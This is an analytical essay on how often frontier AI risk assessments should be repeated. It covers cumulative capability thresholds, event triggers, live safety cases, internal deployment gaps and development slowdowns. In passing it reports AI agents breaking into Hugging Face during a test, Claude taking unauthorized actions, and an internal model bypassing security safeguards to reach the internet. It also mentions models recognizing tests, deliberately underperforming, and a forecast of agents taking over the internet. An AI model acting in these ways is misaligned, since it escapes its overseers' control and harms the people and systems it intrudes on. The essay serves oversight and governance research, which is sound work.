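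Suppose a developer must reassess a model when its score on some dangerous ability rises by more than 20 percent, and the developer then makes five updates that each raise the score by 10 percent.

| Update | Rise since the previous update | Rise since the last assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |

A developer that compares each update with the one before never reaches the limit, although the last version scores 61 percent higher than the model it assessed. If it compares each update with the last assessed model instead, it crosses the limit at the second update. It then reassesses, and that version becomes the new baseline. It crosses the limit again at the fourth update, so it does two assessments instead of none. If it also finishes each assessment before putting the update into use, no version in use ever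 scores more than 10 percent higher than an assessed one.

The EU Code gets this mostly right for developers that want to skip part of the work. A developer can get lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and it may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report, unless the model was on the market before the Code came out. A model that got the lighter treatment therefore shouldn't be able to serve as the reference for the next one, which prevents many minor increases from adding up without a full assessment. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

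Under California's law, a developer deciding whether a model is large enough to count as a frontier model must add up the computing power used in the original training and all later training, so it can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into small steps. But the law doesn't specify what a developer should compare a model with when deciding whether the model has been "substantially" modified. A developer could settle this in its own framework by using the last version it reported on as the baseline.

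A fixed baseline works only if the two measurements are comparable. If a developer tested the old model with 2.5 million tokens per task and tests the new one with 50 million, much of the apparent rise in capability comes from the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same range of budgets, so a developer sometimes has to retest the old model.

An average can also hide a sharp rise in one dangerous ability. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set. A model could improve sharply at hacking, get worse at something harmless and show a total rise of less than 20 percent. Each dangerous ability therefore has to be compared separately.

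The same reasoning applies to changes outside the model. If an assessment records how many people used the model, which tools it had and the known ways around its safeguards, the developer can later check how these have changed. Without that record, the developer could overlook growth from one million users to 100 million because each month's increase seemed ordinary.

### Numbers or judgment

A limit such as 20 percent is easy to check for anyone with access to the test results. The developer and a regulator will get the same answer from the same results, and a developer that ignores that answer has clearly broken the rule. But the number measures only a proxy for risk, and the proxy may track risk less closely over time.

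Training compute is the best-studied example. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in a MIRI program, examined whether developers could get round such a limit by letting smaller models work longer. He estimated that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much computing power per answer to match the larger model's score, though the token counts he gives for one science test imply about 14 times. Developers can therefore get round the limit only to some extent. In his data, extra tokens stopped helping after a certain point, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget.

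He concludes that limits on training compute are still useful, though he is less confident about the future. Developers can use a model's long and expensive reasoning to create training data for the next model, which might be more capable without being larger. He couldn't observe whether they do this on a large scale, but falling costs make it easier.

A number can therefore remain useful for some years even as it becomes a less accurate measure of the risk, provided somebody revises it. Anthropic's experience is less encouraging. In 2024 it replaced several specific testing rules, including one on how much computing power to use in drawing out a model's abilities, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. It also said that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

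Experts can take account of such changes immediately. If they learn that a model has gained permission to start training runs, they don't need a formula to see that the old assessment no longer holds. But the people who make this judgment usually work for the company that wants to use the model. Some of the employees Mills spoke to feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that it may hold back even when this costs it money. Both responses may be sincere, but the companies would still be making the decision themselves.

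Kwon and Casper describe the same trade-off for internal models. A rule could apply when a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This follows the risk closely, but regulators would have to trust the company's own description. The rule could instead apply once a model has used a set amount of computing power since training. That is much easier to verify, but the rule could soon cover a model that checks millions of lines of harmless code and miss one that spends an afternoon with access to the company's security systems.

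Numerical limits and judgment work better together if judgment can add assessments but not cancel them. When a model crosses a numerical limit, the developer has to reassess it, or at least run a quick test and explain in writing to the supervisor why a full assessment isn't necessary. The developer also has to act if something else looks serious, even when the model hasn't crossed a limit. Under this rule, a badly chosen limit mostly causes unnecessary work, and biased judgment can't override a clear result.

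That extra work could be considerable. The EU Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is about half the time a leading developer usually takes to replace its best model with a better one. Developers therefore can't redo the whole assessment after every change, and in most cases they don't have to. If someone finds a new way around the safeguards, developers need to retest the safeguards, but their earlier findings on what the model can do still hold. If the model gets a new tool, they need to reassess the risks that tool makes possible. The main exception is releasing the model's weights, which affects nearly every part of the assessment.

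Whether a company uses numerical thresholds or judgment to decide which changes restart an assessment, it will miss any change that nobody recorded. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring companies to record every modification, evaluation and incident in logs that an inspector could audit. The inspector could then assess the combined effect of small changes that the company had individually called immaterial.

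## Whether a yearly cycle can track frontier AI

The argument against assessing frontier AI once a year rests on three claims, each of which needs some qualification. The claims are that an assessment can guide a decision only if it describes the systems the decision concerns, that frontier systems change materially within a year, and that a yearly cycle produces no new assessment in between. If all three hold, then for most of the year the latest assessment can't guide decisions about the systems people are using.

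### Decisions that an old assessment can still guide

A developer deciding whether to release a model next week needs evidence about that model, but it can decide without such evidence whether its security team is large enough and who should have the power to stop a release.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates how quickly different findings go out of date. Internal auditors check a company's controls and report to its board.

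| What the auditors examine | Examples | How fast findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Dangerous abilities, refusal of harmful requests | Fast | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logging, incident response | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions | Slowly | Low |

They think yearly audits best suit governance and the more stable systems. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and a young AI company may not fit them. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and revised it three more times by the end of May. It had also doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and new departments bring new reporting lines. Governance at such a company may change more slowly than its models but still too much for a yearly audit to keep up.

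Governance can also look sound while the actual controls fail. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a US credit bureau that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

Some findings about models last longer than others. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to argue that a model is safe on three grounds: it lacks the ability to cause harm, it isn't inclined to, and the company's controls would stop it. The paper expects arguments from lack of ability to weaken first. By contrast, a year-old finding that a model could help with a cyberattack is still a useful warning about its successors.

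### How many releases are material

Not every release needs a new assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic together set eleven new company records on Epoch AI's capabilities index between August 2025 and June 2026, but some improved on the previous record by only a tiny amount. If a change counts as material when a model scores at least three points above the last one assessed, which is roughly the margin of error on a recent score, then OpenAI, starting from GPT-5, would have needed new assessments for GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic, starting from Claude Opus 4.1, would have needed them for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Across both companies, a new assessment would have been due an average of 95 days after the previous one.

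Ignoring small steps therefore removes almost half of the assessments, but the rest are still only about three months apart. A yearly interval would be too long even with a much looser threshold. A threshold of ten points, half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would have required a new assessment after six months at Anthropic and less than nine at OpenAI.

How much this matters depends on how close models are to causing serious harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers (Amodei, 2026). This is one person's forecast, but if it is even roughly right, an assessment that was accurate in September 2026 could become dangerously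 wrong before the next yearly one replaced it.

### Assessing models before they exist

An assessment would stay current for longer if it also covered models that the developer hasn't built yet. Insurers already look ahead this way. In its *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 11/008* (2012), EIOPA asks them to estimate their capital needs over several years, though it dropped an earlier requirement for yearly figures. An insurer that plans to expand its flood business by a fifth can include the expansion in this year's assessment, so it doesn't have to redo the assessment when the expansion happens.

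AI developers can do the same for changes they control, such as the tools they intend to add. Capabilities are harder to plan for. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers specify what an aircraft control system must do before they build it, while AI developers discover what a model can do after training it. Anthropic gave up its sixfold safety buffer because it couldn't confidently predict what its models would be able to do. Trends can also break, as the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss did in February 2026.

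A forward-looking assessment therefore needs to state the conditions under which it holds. A developer might write that the assessment applies to any model that can't complete tasks longer than 40 hours and has no access to the company's training systems. Once a model fails either condition, the assessment lapses, whatever the date. This seems sensible, but the conditions are event triggers, and someone has to test each new model against them.

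### Why triggers alone are not enough

Insurers and banks have always supplemented scheduled risk assessments with ones prompted by events, so a yearly cycle doesn't have to delay every reassessment until the next scheduled date. But assessments prompted by events can also be slow. In 2020, large US banks' new capital plans were due almost eight months after the pandemic was declared, which is enough time for a leading AI developer to replace its best model four times.

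If event triggers for AI worked faster, a regulator might drop scheduled assessments and require a new one only when something important changes. Incidents sometimes lead to quick action. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after three incidents that it disclosed in July. The company also stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. A fixed schedule would not have required either step at that moment, but an incident trigger works only after something has gone wrong.

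Triggers meant to work earlier usually depend on the developer's own judgment, and when a trigger would impose heavy burdens, the developer has a reason to find that nothing has changed. According to GovAI, Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy in February. Reaching a higher danger threshold would have forced the company to adopt very burdensome safeguards or even to pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A report with a fixed date is due whether or not the company makes such a declaration.

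A trigger sensitive enough to catch gradual change will also produce many false alarms. Suppose a developer changes an internal model 200 times a year, and only two of those changes matter. A quick check that catches 90% of important changes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would raise about twelve alarms a year, ten of them false. Staff may then examine later alarms less carefully. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue" when audits are too frequent, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cautions outside auditors against overreacting to changes.

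Triggered assessments are also hard to compare with each other. They take place when someone already suspects a problem, so a run of bad results could mean that risks are rising, or only that staff have become better at noticing them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of whether a developer's staff still understand the research that AI does for them, with some of the work chosen at random so that auditors can follow trends.

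Random audits also have a known chance of finding a fault. If one piece of work in ten is faulty and the faults are independent, 29 random audits have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Nobody can make this calculation if auditors look only where someone has raised an alarm. A fixed calendar date doesn't depend on what anyone suspects, though it isn't random and a company can tidy up before it.

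Reviews triggered by an event are often hurried as well. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a rapid review of an unexpected problem takes six to eight weeks, and it gives only limited assurance. At the current pace of releases, a developer's next leading model would arrive about when the review of the last one ended. A fixed schedule can also rush staff, as Anthropic found with its three-month tests, but they can plan for a date they already know.

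### Continuously updated safety cases

Some researchers want assessments to be updated continuously. Their proposals build on the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists its parts as objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case is valid. Anyone reading a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. An AI safety case would have to change much more often than one in aviation or nuclear power, which mostly stays the same until engineers change the design or the next certification is due.

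Suppose a developer claims that its internal model can't copy its own weights out of the company unnoticed. The evidence is a test from March, in which security staff told the model to try and it failed. The test supports the claim only while the model's version, permissions and limits on outgoing data stay the same. Software can monitor those conditions. If someone gives the model a new permission in April, the software marks the March test as out of date, and the claim counts as unproven until staff repeat the test.

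Brundage and colleagues call a scheme of this kind *live certification*. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse automatically if one of them changed materially. They also want things that change faster to be checked more often. Auditors would examine governance and security in depth once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as a system's settings and how people use it.

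Lee and colleagues describe the tools that developers and regulators would need: a builder that turns new test results into a new version of the safety case, a validator that helps the regulator check it, and a registry that stores the approved versions. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), which concerns autonomous systems, cites methods that give each claim a degree of confidence and adjust it as evidence comes in. Confidence in a claim can then fall gradually, which might help with slow drift. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds continuous recertification in several safety-critical fields and describes a program that monitors AI for medical imaging across many hospitals and clinics.

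Those systems have much narrower jobs than a frontier model. The case study by Lee and colleagues also covers a narrow system, which evaluates bids for government contracts. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a system that can write software, run experiments and talk to millions of people.

Software can also monitor only the conditions that someone thought to list, so if users discover a new kind of misuse, every claim in the safety case may still count as valid.

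The slowest evidence would still be gathered periodically. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, so a "live" safety case might combine current settings with capability tests from a month earlier. Faster automated tests could run every day, but a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, and running the test more often would not correct that error. Delaney and colleagues want developers to measure how well models recognize tests, and to allow for models that deliberately do badly.

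Frequent testing also makes it easy to confuse a change in the test with a change in the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) deals with organizations that use another company's language model, which the provider can change at any time. It recommends recording which version of the model answered each request, along with the prompt and scoring rules of each audit, so that auditors can tell the two kinds of change apart. It also recommends a new audit whenever the provider announces that it is retiring a model or redirecting requests to another one.

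Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus yet on how large a change in an AI system should require a new certificate. People still have to choose that threshold, though automation can then apply it quickly and consistently.

### An invented year

To compare the timing rules, suppose a developer releases a better model every 50 days, from day 50 to day 350 of a year. On day 0, it assesses its newest public model. Staff use each new model internally for 60 days before its release. Every new model needs its own assessment, models don't change once staff start using them, and assessments take no time.

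Sixty days of internal use is realistic. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it.

| Timing rule | Assessments in the year | Days when the newest public model is unassessed | Days with an unassessed model in internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
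| Yearly, public models only | 1 | 315 | 365 |
| Every six months, public models only | 2 | 297 | 365 |
| Quarterly, public models only | 4 | 261 | 365 |
| Quarterly, internal models too | 4 | 38 | 251 |
| Before each release | 7 | 0 | 365 |
| Before each model's internal use | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Before each release, with a release only every 100 days | 3 | 0 | 205 |

Under the yearly rule, the newest public model is unassessed for 315 days, from the first release until the end of the year. A second assessment on day 182 covers the model released on day 150, but that model remains the newest for only 18 more days, until the next release on day 200. Quarterly assessments on days 91, 182 and 273 cover the newest model for 9, 18 and 27 days.

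The pattern is general. If releases come every *R* days and assessments every *T* days, the newest public model is unassessed for an average share of

1 − *R*/(2*T*)

of the time when *T* is longer than *R*, and *T*/(2*R*) when it is shorter. With a release every 50 days, that comes to 93 percent under a yearly rule and 73 percent under a quarterly one. (The invented year is a little kinder because it starts with a fresh assessment and no new release for 50 days.) To bring the share down to 10 percent, the developer would have to assess its newest model every ten days.

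Counting days understates the value of shorter intervals, because a day counts the same whether the last assessment is one release behind or seven. By the end of the year, the yearly assessment is seven releases behind. The six-monthly one is never more than four behind, and the quarterly one never more than two.

But assuming that assessments take no time makes the periodic rules look better than they are. Suppose each report appears 30 days after its coverage date, the longest gap that Anthropic's policy allows. The quarterly reports would come out on days 121, 212 and 303, and would miss the models released on days 100, 200 and 300 respectively. The newest public model would be unassessed for 315 days, the same as under the yearly rule.

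Including internal models in the quarterly assessments helps more than assessing more often. It cuts the 261 days to 38, because the developer has already assessed most models by the time it releases them. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a model doesn't change between its first internal use and its release. In practice, developers keep training and adjusting their models during that time, so the early assessment would need an update.

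If every model is assessed before release, the public never uses an unassessed model, but staff still use at least one every day of the year. Staff use each model for 60 days before its release, and releases are 50 days apart, so they start using the next unassessed model before the previous one is released. On 70 days of the year, they have two unassessed models in use.

### Who favors each remedy, and what it costs

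The best-known rule with a shorter interval is California's, which by default requires a summary every three months but covers only internal use. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly or six-monthly audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. A full audit can take several weeks and occupies both the auditors and the safety and engineering staff who answer their questions. In the invented year, even a quarterly schedule fails to cover the newest public model most of the time.

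The EU Code and the state laws rely mainly on assessment before release, with periodic duties as a backstop. This rule protects the public from unassessed models most effectively, and it requires seven assessments in the invented year. It can delay each launch, it creates pressure to finish assessments in time, and it leaves a gap in assessment while developers use models internally before release.

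The scheme proposed by Delaney and colleagues would close most of that gap. The developer assesses whether an internal system is riskier than any it has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If so, the developer checks whether its existing safety case still holds, and has 14 days to update the case if it doesn't. The developer also reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up. A developer that always took the full 14 days would have an unassessed model in internal use for about 100 days of the invented year, instead of 365.

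Reusing recent test results and treating a single new tool as too minor to count on its own both reduce the work of assessment. If nothing important has changed, a quarterly report can largely repeat the last one. Even so, researchers may have to wait for a model that would speed up their work, while competitors without such a rule would not have to wait.

Developers could not follow a rule against any internal use before an assessment, because they have to run the model to test it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) rightly counts testing as internal use, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A workable rule would allow testing in a closed environment first, then require the developer to complete the assessment before the model starts on privileged tasks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses that term for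 tasks that include generating training data and maintaining the company's core systems.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also proposes placing outside assessors inside the company, where they could examine how it monitors its internal models and what permissions those models have. Amodei compares this to the bank supervisors who work alongside bank staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could notice a change without waiting for the company to declare it significant. But the company has to trust outsiders with some of its most sensitive information, and the evaluators have to stay independent of colleagues they see every day.

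A yearly review of the whole company could supplement these more frequent checks. Brundage and colleagues favor reviewing governance, safety culture and security every six months or every year, and the EU Code requires a yearly assessment of each developer's framework. Such a review takes few resources compared with repeated model tests, and it is a good time to check whether the triggers worked. Reviewers could also list every change the developer judged immaterial during the year and consider their combined effect. They would learn much less about whether a model due out the next month is safe.

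The last remedy is to slow model development instead of speeding up assessments. If capabilities grew half as fast, an assessment would become outdated half as fast, with no extra reports. In the hypothetical year, doubling the time between releases cuts the number of assessments before release from seven to three, and the number of days with an unassessed model in internal use from 365 to 205.

Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, most of one release interval in the invented year. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the delay may grow if Amodei isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic will also try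 waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Fourteen days is enough for a quick assessment, but is only about half the month Anthropic once planned for a full round of tests.

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained access to the internet. Both companies acknowledge that they could fall behind competitors by going slower. Amodei therefore wants industry-wide legislation that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He opposes a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also says some forms of coordination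 between companies would need government support to be legal.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the race between companies is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown could help the leader stay ahead, so a company's own choice of pace deserves the same suspicion as its judgment that a change wasn't significant.

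If a company only stops releasing models, the public won't be using unassessed ones, but staff may be using internal models that get further ahead of the last assessment every month. Delaying training slows both releases and the development of internal models.
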